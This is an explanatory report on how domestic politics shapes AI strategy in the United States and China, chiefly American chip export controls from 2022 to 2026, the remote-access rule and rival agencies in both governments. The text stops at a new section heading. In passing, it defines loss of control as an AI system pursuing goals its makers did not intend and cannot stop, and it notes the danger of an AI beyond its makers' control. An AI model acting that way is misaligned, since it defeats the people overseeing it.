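# How domestic politics shapes AI strategy in the United States and China

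## Who decides about AI in Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are the two leading developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each government treats the other as its main rival, and each makes its choices about AI under domestic pressure, which comes from voters and company executives in the United States and from party superiors and competing ministries in China. Most people expect a Democratic president to handle AI quite differently from a Republican one, and an elected government quite differently from a one-party state. A contrary claim is that political orientation matters less for AI than people expect. "Political orientation" can mean the type of regime (electoral democracy or one-party state) or the party or leader in power. The two are easy to confuse, but evidence about the effect of one is weak evidence about the effect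 of the other.

### Washington

The president can act fastest. An executive order binds federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and the president appoints and can dismiss the secretaries who run the departments. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (White House, 2026) lists actions the Trump administration had taken by June 2026. The Department of War had announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, and Trump had signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. The list also includes a national legislative framework from March, which is not binding unless Congress passes it.

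A president answers to voters, although the Constitution bars Trump from another term. He also hears from people whose companies stand to gain or lose from his decisions. R&D World reported that Trump was due to sign an AI order on May 21, 2026, but canceled the ceremony hours beforehand. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had called him to argue that the order's 90-day review window would slow American laboratories against China. They were making the China argument, a common claim in American domestic debate that a restriction on AI should be rejected because it would let China win. Their argument delayed the order by weeks, and Trump then signed a nearly identical one.

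The Commerce Department has the strongest legal authority over AI of any department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export controls, which require a licence to send listed chips, equipment or services to certain countries or users. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used that power against an American developer, Anthropic, in a dispute that led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios, in *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), called the result a de facto licensing regime that could extend to other laboratories. The Treasury administers financial sanctions and chairs the committee that screens foreign investment. It is not directly in charge of AI testing, but its secretary, Scott Bessent, became central to AI policy. Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to him, and he persuaded the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles,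 to take seriously what Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, could do to the financial sector. The National Security Council, which coordinates defence, intelligence and foreign policy for the president, cannot issue rules to companies, and Axios did not name it among the centres of AI policy in June.

Formal powers are therefore a poor guide to influence. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a fight among Commerce, the intelligence agencies and pro-industry officials over who would regulate AI. It reported that the fight had left Washington without a framework weeks after Mythos appeared. By June, according to Axios, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were clashing over the same issue.

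In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate all this, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not AI that far exceeds human beings.) Clayton and three other officials lead the force and report to Trump and Wiles, according to the announcement that AFP quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Under its charter, as summarised in Cybernews's *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, the force is to report within 120 days and find ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, so it can coordinate but has no new power over companies. In November Clayton also took temporary charge of the White House cyber office, as Vedomosti reported in *В США назначили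 временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026), citing Axios. On December 3 members of the force met the six companies behind a voluntary White House accord. They agreed on deadlines, including one for each company to have an external auditor by the end of the year, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Congress passes laws and approves spending, and its members answer to voters in their own states and districts. From January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 54 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, according to The Tribune's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*. They will be able to hold hearings, issue subpoenas and block nominees. Passing laws will be harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. According to the law firm Akin's *A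 Political Shakeup* (2026), overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore forecasts that oversight will come first. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. A bill on binding standards or developers' liability would need Republican votes or would have to be attached to a must-pass spending or defence bill.

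AI did not decide that election, which the Tribune attributed mainly to the cost of living and the war with Iran. In an October survey cited by National Law Review, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI, which suggests that a politician risks little by supporting regulation. But that figure doesn't measure how many of those voters would turn against a politician who did nothing.

States can regulate AI too, and their legislators and governors answer to state voters. Without a federal law, laws in California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois will probably remain the baseline for companies. The Trump administration wants preemption, a federal law or order that overrides or blocks state laws. Rubin, Gass and colleagues explain that Trump's order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from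 states with "onerous" ones. Federal judges would decide those challenges. They serve for life and don't answer to voters, but they can rule only on disputes that somebody brings to them.

### Beijing

In China the Communist Party holds the power and the state does most of the administering, though many offices belong to both. Xi Jinping leads the party. Below him are the Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee, then party commissions that give direction in each policy field. The State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, issues the large development plans. The China analyst Matt Sheehan describes this system in detail in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, but warns that outsiders struggle to understand its turf wars and that parts of his account are informed speculation. By his account, ministry-level bodies issue nearly all AI regulations. They need political approval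 from above but work out the requirements themselves.

| Body | Work on AI | Leadership above it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces binding rules on algorithms and generative AI; runs registration and testing before release | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry | Coordinates AI policy across ministries; leads AI Plus, the programme to put AI to use across the economy and government | State Council; links to Li Qiang and to Vice Premiers Ding Xuexiang and He Lifeng |
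| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promotes industrial uses; co-signs CAC rules and supplies standards and testing | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Advises on long-term scientific direction; funds major projects | Central Science and Technology Commission, under Ding Xuexiang |

Ministries act on the leadership's instructions fairly quickly. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on developing and regulating AI, with a lecture by the engineer Zheng Nanning, according to Geopolitechs's *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. On June 3, less than six weeks later, MIIT's leaders met to turn Xi's directives into a work programme covering infrastructure, standards and faster deployment of large models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization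 Under Xi's 'New National System'*. Provincial and city governments supply much of the money and land. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the 2017 national AI plan as a catalyst that mobilised ministries, research institutes, local governments and private companies. The legislature has moved more slowly, and Chinese courts do not strike down party policy. The National People's Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, as Legal 500 notes in *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, but has published no draft.

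Voters cannot remove these officials. The party's Organization Department manages senior appointments, and superiors judge their subordinates partly on whether they meet current targets. Scholars have long disagreed about how much promotion depends on results and how much on ties to a patron. As an example of such ties, He Lifeng helped run and then headed the NDRC between 2014 and 2022 before rising to vice premier, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie succeeded him as its head. Either way, officials have reason to please their superiors. Once the leadership names AI as a priority, provincial leaders have reason to produce visible AI projects whether or not local firms need them, and to fear a scandal in their provinces.

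China's leaders have assigned authority over AI in ways that reflect their fears. They gave AI regulation to the CAC, a party-centred body whose rules on algorithms and generative AI aimed mainly to keep these technologies from disrupting existing controls on online content. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the leaders grew more worried about falling behind. In Sheehan's account, the gap with the United States led them to reconsider the balance between control and growth, after they had just spent two years disciplining technology companies. They apparently made the NDRC coordinator of AI policy without announcing it. The following year they created a National Data Administration under the NDRC, which took some authority over data from the CAC. American chip restrictions also made them fear dependence on foreign suppliers. More recently, bodies under the CAC have turned their attention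 to the risks of cyberattacks, AI agents and loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it.

Chinese agencies still bargain with one another under one-party rule. In 2024 Chinese officials debated whether to found an AI safety institute, partly because foreign contacts had told them that China could not hope to join an international network of such institutes without one. Agencies competed to control it. The result was an association of existing organisations, and Sheehan doubts that it has any power beyond that of its members.

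### The companies and the gap between them

The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most of their top models are closed, meaning customers pay for access but can't download the model. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai lead in China, and they release many of their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In dealing with government, American executives can call the president, while Chinese firms work under laws and policy documents that the Jamestown Foundation interprets as imposing quasi-public obligations on them.

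The size of the gap between the two groups depends on the measure. In April, Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that China's top models were "several months or more" behind the American frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, compared open with closed models on an index that combines many tests. It found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones since January 2026 by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5, from the same week in April, scored 158.2, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

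The four-month lag is only a rough measure of China's distance from America, because Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, and OpenAI and Google have released open ones. The index also covers only models that developers have made available for testing, so it excludes any that laboratories are holding back. The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

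The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber skills. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched American models that were four months older. On a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and they lack the active defenders a real network would have. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from cyber skills, or assuming that open models will soon repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5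 made in April. A later joint British and American evaluation supports that caution. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, The Decoder reported.

The difference in money is much larger. Chan told Congress that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, an average of less than $18 billion a year, while Microsoft alone had spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. These figures, several of them plans, cover individual firms rather than all private investment in either country. They leave out the small companies that produce several of China's best models, and public money such as China's new $138 billion venture fund. Spending also does not translate directly into capability. Chan said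 Chinese laboratories stay close on so much less compute (the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that trains and runs AI models) partly through more efficient designs, smuggled chips, computers rented abroad and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

A gap of months between American and Chinese AI matters politically because an American executive can say that any delay would forfeit the lead, and a Chinese minister can say that one more push would close the gap.

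### Three versions of the claim

"Politics matters less than expected" can mean at least three different things, and a person may accept one and reject the others.

The claim about party, which concerns only Washington, is that American AI policy comes out much the same whichever party governs. Trump's record supplies evidence on both sides. In January 2025 he ordered officials to end the measures that Joe Biden's administration had adopted to regulate advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. That shift came with a new president, not new technology. Some 15 months later, Axios's *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the same White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, because AI had crossed a threshold that no administration could ignore. This time the technology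 had changed under the same president. If party matters, policy should change sharply when power changes hands, in ways that new technology and new events do not explain.

The convergence claim holds that the American and Chinese governments, facing the same technology and each other, arrive at similar policies. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" in Washington, in which officials who reject regulation steer companies case by case without clear rules. A reader might take that for a description of Beijing. In May 2026, the CAC, NDRC and MIIT jointly issued opinions on AI agents that, in Trivium China's summary, aim to speed up development and strengthen security together, a pairing that many American officials would endorse. But two governments can use similar instruments for different ends, and a licence that protects banks from hackers has little in common with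 one that protects a party from criticism. The opposing view expects the regimes to respond differently to the same problem because their rulers have different things to protect.

The front-runner claim is that the outcome for the world would be similar whichever country led in AI. One reason to believe it is that an AI system beyond its makers' control would be dangerous whatever their nationality. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, argues against the claim because China requires its models to uphold "core socialist values", and cheap Chinese models and surveillance systems are already spreading abroad. But some of his other points support the claim. He doubts that either country will hold a lead long enough to impose its values, thinks American AI may already be eroding American values, and recalls that engineers with libertarian ideals built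 an internet that China then turned into a tool of censorship. If it does matter which country leads, that country's systems and rules should spread its political values to other countries, and the effect should outlast the lead.

### Four questions for each decision

Eight cases, from the American chip controls of 2022 to the prospect of one country building the most powerful AI first, test these claims. The same four questions apply to each: who decided, what they stood to gain or lose at home, what the rivalry with the other country added, and whether a different government would have chosen otherwise.

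Explaining who decided requires naming people and offices, because "Washington" in June 2026 could mean Lutnick, Bessent or Cairncross, who wanted different things. Domestic gains and losses include votes, donations, promotion and control of a policy field. The effect of the US-China rivalry is harder to isolate, because people who invoke China often have other reasons for wanting the same result. For example, Musk and Zuckerberg may well have believed that a 90-day review would help Chinese laboratories, but they also own companies that the review would have delayed.

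We cannot observe what a government that was not in power would have chosen, so we can only answer the last question indirectly, from what the previous administration did in similar circumstances, what the opposition proposed at the time, and how the other regime handled the same problem. Each kind of evidence has a weakness. Opposition parties promise things they would not do in office, and by the time a new administration arrives, AI models are usually more capable than the ones its predecessor faced.

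## American controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, linked together and running for weeks. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. American export law applies to many goods made abroad with American designs or equipment, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can stop a Taiwanese-made chip from reaching China even if it never passes through the United States. Trump used that power in his first term to cut off the Chinese telecoms company Huawei from foreign chipmakers. Biden extended it to AI chips for the whole of China.

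### Biden's three rules

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, with a presumption that it would refuse. The Biden administration justified the controls on military grounds, saying China could use such chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and improve surveillance. Three weeks earlier, national security adviser Jake Sullivan had announced a broader goal. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in chips and now needed "as large of a lead as possible."

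The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its processing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. These were versions of its restricted chips with slower connections but nearly all the processing power. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of the R1 system that made the company famous in January 2025, on 2,048 H800s.

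BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection limit and judging chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Chips at or above 4,800 TPP needed a licence, as did some smaller chips with high performance for their area. The H800 had more than three times the TPP limit, so Nvidia could no longer sell it in China. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has 2,368 TPP but plenty of fast memory, making it better at running models than at training them.

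The 2023 rule also barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for" a company headquartered in China or Macau. It did not specify whether chips that a Chinese company only rented were "for" that company. According to a commentary in The National Law Review (2026), chip sales to China then fell, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips. Data centres there could apparently rent computing power to Chinese customers legally, and some of the chips probably went on to China illegally.

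Five days before Biden left office in January 2025, his officials published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set terms for chip exports to the rest of the world. Close allies could buy freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred. Nvidia publicly attacked the rule. Companies did not have to comply until May, so the decision whether to enforce it fell to Trump. That month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it, in the same week that Trump was in the Gulf promoting large chip deals. BIS did not replace the rule for 18 months.

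### The H20 and the H200

At first Trump was stricter than Biden. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales of a chip that Biden had allowed. In July it relented. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) credits lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with helping to win the reversal. Lutnick said at the time that the H20 was part of a trade deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. Both explanations may be right, since the deal gave Trump a gain he could point to in return for a concession that Huang wanted anyway. Trump said he then asked Nvidia for 20% of its H20 revenue from China and settled for 15%.

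The H200 was a much larger concession. Its total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832 is almost seven times that of the H20. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Trump announced in December 2025, after an October summit with Xi, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. He called the payment a tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration imposed an import duty on the chips when they enter the United States from Taiwan on their way to China. Trump did not include Blackwell, Nvidia's newer and more powerful generation of chips.

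BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Sellers had to show that American customers had adequate supply, and they could send China no more than half the volume they sold in the United States. The chips also had to pass independent testing in the United States.

Much of the public information about the licences comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which released the data in November under a clause in the export control law. BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties by May 11, 2026, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for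 Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as having ties to the Chinese military. It was unclear how many of the approved chips had shipped, according to *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (Goel, 2026). Nvidia described its shipments as limited, and the Chinese government had restricted some purchases.

### How the remote-access rule works

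While BIS was licensing direct sales, Chinese companies could still go abroad to rent chips they were not allowed to buy, including the newest ones. BIS released a rule against this on November 16, 2026. It took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the seller knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, certain customers with access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP," the combined TPP of all the chips in question. An H100 or H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832 (1,979 × 8), so 758 of them exceed the threshold. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach it, according to estimates in The National Law Review's commentary.

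| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The new threshold is a small amount of computing by the standards of frontier AI. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 was 2.7 times as large. The abandoned Diffusion Rule let each customer buy 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. However, that rule limited purchases, while the new threshold measures what a data centre provides to its customers.

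The rule covers access by companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid it by renting chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says a licence is also necessary when someone else uses the chips to train or supply models for such a company. BIS adds up the access at "linked data centers" that share work, so an operator can't split one large contract between two sites to avoid the rule. It exempts recommendation systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

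Sellers must now find out who a data centre's clients are. BIS expects them to collect the data centre's own checks on those clients, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knew about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The seller must also warn the data centre that it will need a licence if it later starts serving covered customers above the threshold.

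The rule also applies to data centre operators that had no part in importing the chips. BIS treats a switch from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer of the hardware, even if the chips do not move. Operators that already provide "significant" computing power to covered customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. This part of the rule does not exempt American companies that run data centres abroad.

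A second part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS believes chips sent to these five countries have a higher than normal risk of being diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence again, with an exception for preapproved parties. According to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), BIS could also punish governments that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from their countries. The rule's remaining provisions make it harder for Chinese companies to have foreign factories make advanced chips they have designed, and formally repeal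 the Diffusion Rule. The repeal also removed Biden's export control on the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models, according to a summary in The National Law Review (2026).

Suppose a Malaysian operator wants 1,000 H200s and plans to rent 800 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The 800 chips total about 12.7 million TPP, which is above the threshold, so the seller needs a licence because of the customer. A separate provision requires a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. If the operator rents out only 700, the total falls to 11.1 million, below the threshold. But BIS now says that its 2023 rule already covered any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power, and this customer would use 70%. An operator with 10,000 chips could rent 700 to the same customer without triggering either control on rentals, though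 it would still need a licence to bring the chips into Malaysia.

That reading of the 2023 rule makes some past rentals illegal in retrospect, and BIS has invited companies to report their own violations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has authority for everything in the new rule. BIS used to tell cloud companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud access, which suggests that BIS thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill. A company with a large rental business in Malaysia may therefore have good reason to challenge the rule in court.

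### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, neither of which has the power to issue export controls. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Commerce may have used the wording to disown the rule, or its rivals may have used it to take credit. Shortly beforehand, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process who said Commerce was completing such a rule, which does not fit easily with the press release. Commerce may have had a draft that the Treasury and the National Security Council replaced or forced it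 to release.

Treasury and Commerce had been fighting over chips for months. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), which draws on six unnamed sources, reports that Trump approved action against companies that officials suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China in May, in August and again on November 5, and that Lutnick's department did not carry it out each time. At the November meeting, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth and trade representative Jamieson Greer supported Bessent, as did Musk when Trump telephoned him. Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war with China, lost the argument, and then offered to "develop some options." A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. Most of the sources probably came from the side that wanted action, so the account may be unfair to Lutnick, but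 the press release supports the claim that Treasury had lost patience with Commerce.

Lutnick's motives are unclear. Selling chips to China was the president's policy, and a commerce secretary has a natural interest in exports. *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) also relays a New York Times report linking Lutnick's family's firm to a Malaysian data centre that may serve Tencent. If true, this would be a conflict of interest, but not evidence that the link influenced his decisions.

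Nvidia had a financial interest in delay. Customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8%, of its revenue in the three months to July 26, 2026. That figure can include sales of chips installed outside China, the business that the remote-access rule restricts. Huang also had unusually good access to Trump. According to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), he testified in December that he had regularly deleted his messages with the president. He also testified that the White House had solicited Nvidia's reported $25 million donation to Trump's new ballroom, and said he considered it an honour to contribute.

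Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, was under American investigation over possible smuggling, and it denies wrongdoing. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports that Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, helped arrange $12 billion in deals between the company and Nvidia, and that some of those chips may have ended up in China.

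BIS released the rule four days after Huang resigned and less than two weeks after the Democrats won Congress. The scandal probably explains the rule's timing but not its content, which officials had been working on since before the scandal. Lutnick had been able to stall while few people outside the government were watching, but by mid-November further delay would have looked like protecting a company at the centre of a spy story. BIS issued the rule as an "interim final" rule, which let it take effect without the usual period of public comment beforehand.

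### Congress and the weeks after the rule

Members of both parties have wanted tighter controls than Trump has, but they have so far mostly failed to pass them into law. In 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against it, the White House opposed it, and congressional leaders dropped it in December, days before Trump announced the H200 sales. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, then sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales.

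The politics have since become more favourable to such bills. Michael McCaul, a senior Republican on foreign affairs, expects both parties to support chip legislation in the next Congress, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, has promised public hearings once his party takes over in January. Trump could still veto a chip bill.

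The administration has made few changes to its policy since November 19. Bessent, who had pushed hardest for action, said on November 20 that no more restrictions on the sale of older Nvidia chips were necessary. He had apparently wanted to stop rentals and smuggling, not to end the H200 programme. Nvidia nevertheless stopped shipping H200s to China that week, even under existing licences. Trump also lobbied Nvidia's board on Huang's behalf, and it reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. Huang denies that Trump pressured the board, although Trump has said that its members were easy to convince once the share price began to fall.

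In late November Commerce also put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, its export blacklist, with a presumption that it will refuse any licence, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The listing may have less effect than it seems. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who worked on export controls, argued that Commerce had failed to apply the provision covering foreign-made goods. That would matter a great deal because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said at the end of the month that the administration would tighten controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

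### The case for selling and the case for denial

Huang argues that a ban would help China's chipmakers. If Chinese developers can't buy Nvidia's chips, he says, they will buy from Huawei, giving it the money and experience to catch up and eventually compete abroad. Selling them Nvidia's chips would keep them writing software for those chips and dependent on an American supplier. *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he has put the size of China's AI market at $50 billion. He accepts that national security should set some limits on sales.

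The main argument for denial is that if the next few years are the most important in AI, it matters little that China might make good chips of its own in the 2030s. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January that America should not sell the chips because sales would give Chinese industry a boost. Supporters of denial also point out that Beijing wants self-sufficiency whatever Washington does, so American sales would add to China's supply without slowing China's own chip industry. Rubio told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping America's technological edge. Those controls suggest a weakness in Huang's case, because as long as China lacks the best machines, banning Nvidia's chips can increase demand for Chinese ones without enabling Chinese factories to make enough of them.

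Both men would profit from the policies they recommend, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories. They disagree mostly about how soon China could replace Nvidia's chips at scale, and how much AI progress will happen before then. In other American debates about AI, people almost always cite competition with China as a reason to regulate less, but in this one both sides say their policy would beat China. The rivalry therefore makes chip policy more important to politicians without settling whether the United States should sell the chips.

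### Whether the controls slow Chinese AI

The gap between American and Chinese models offers little obvious evidence that the controls worked. The best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the frontier in early 2026, and AISI found that their lag in cyber skills had shrunk since 2025. If the controls had worked as Sullivan hoped, the gap would probably have grown in the three and a half years after October 2022.

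The controls were never strict, however, so the comparison is not a fair test of strict controls. Chinese companies legally bought H800s until late 2023 and H20s for most of the time since. They also rented better chips in Southeast Asia and obtained smuggled ones. Huang had denied for years that smuggling was a real problem, but he told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that computers containing restricted Nvidia chips do reach China, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. Nobody has published a reliable count of smuggled chips. Distillation further complicates the comparison because it lets a Chinese laboratory benefit indirectly from the chips that trained an American model.

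Other evidence suggests that a shortage of compute does hold Chinese companies back. DeepSeek acknowledged in December 2025 that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. Nvidia and AMD would hardly have applied to sell 3.4 million chips if Chinese buyers could have bought equally good ones at home. Even Global Times quoted a Chinese industry expert, Xiang Ligang, who expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to persist "for quite some time," partly because large training clusters cost so much. The same article cites a forecast, reported by CNBC, that tighter access to chips and limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027. The remote-access rule is too recent to have affected any model now on sale.

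Some evidence also supports Huang's prediction that controls encourage Chinese chipmakers. Analysts told Global Times that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already do much of the work of running finished models, and that a long halt in H200 shipments would speed up the switch to Chinese chips. Global Times is a state newspaper with reason to present American pressure as futile, and its manufacturing figures are weak evidence. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, increased its monthly capacity by about 10% in a year, but that total includes ordinary chips for cars and appliances. Xiang himself named the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, as a remaining bottleneck.

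The controls have probably made Chinese AI more expensive and limited how many users Chinese companies can serve and how many large experiments they can run. They have not stopped Chinese laboratories from matching American models some months later. Nobody knows how much a complete ban, enforced from the beginning, would have widened the gap, or how much unrestricted sales by Nvidia would have narrowed it.

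### The party or the president

Party explains only some of the changes in US chip policy. Biden's administration designed the Diffusion Rule, and Trump's dropped it within four months of taking office. But Trump's first important decision on chips for China, the H20 ban of April 2025, was tighter than Biden's policy. He reversed the ban in July, and in December he allowed sales of the far more powerful H200. By then he had made a trade truce with Xi Jinping and listened to months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

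The argument over chips divides Republicans from one another far more than it divides them from Democrats. Republicans in Congress did not follow Trump. Mast and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, have pressed for stricter controls through much of his term, often alongside Democrats such as Meeks. Within the cabinet, Lutnick disagreed with Rubio and Bessent.

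A Democratic president would probably have kept the H200 out of China, since Biden had banned the weaker H800. A Republican president who shared Rubio's views quite possibly would have done the same. Both seem even less likely to have granted licences in exchange for a percentage of the revenue. Under national security law, officials are supposed to decide whether a sale is safe, and a payment to the Treasury does not change what a Chinese laboratory can do with the chip. The revenue share looks like Trump's own idea, and it meant he could trade the controls for magnets, money or a calmer relationship with Xi.

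Even so, Trump's freedom to bargain had limits. He never allowed Nvidia's best chips to be sold to China, and in November his administration restricted overseas chip rentals while he was meeting Xi in Asia, despite Lutnick's warning of a trade war. The new threshold is lower than the one in Biden's Diffusion Rule, but Trump's administration had licensed direct sales to Chinese companies of more than 1,100 times the number of chips needed to cross it. Since 2022, presidents of both parties have accepted that China should not have the best American chips, but they have differed over how far below the best to set the limit. Trump has changed that limit three times in two years.

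## China's refusal of chips it was allowed to buy

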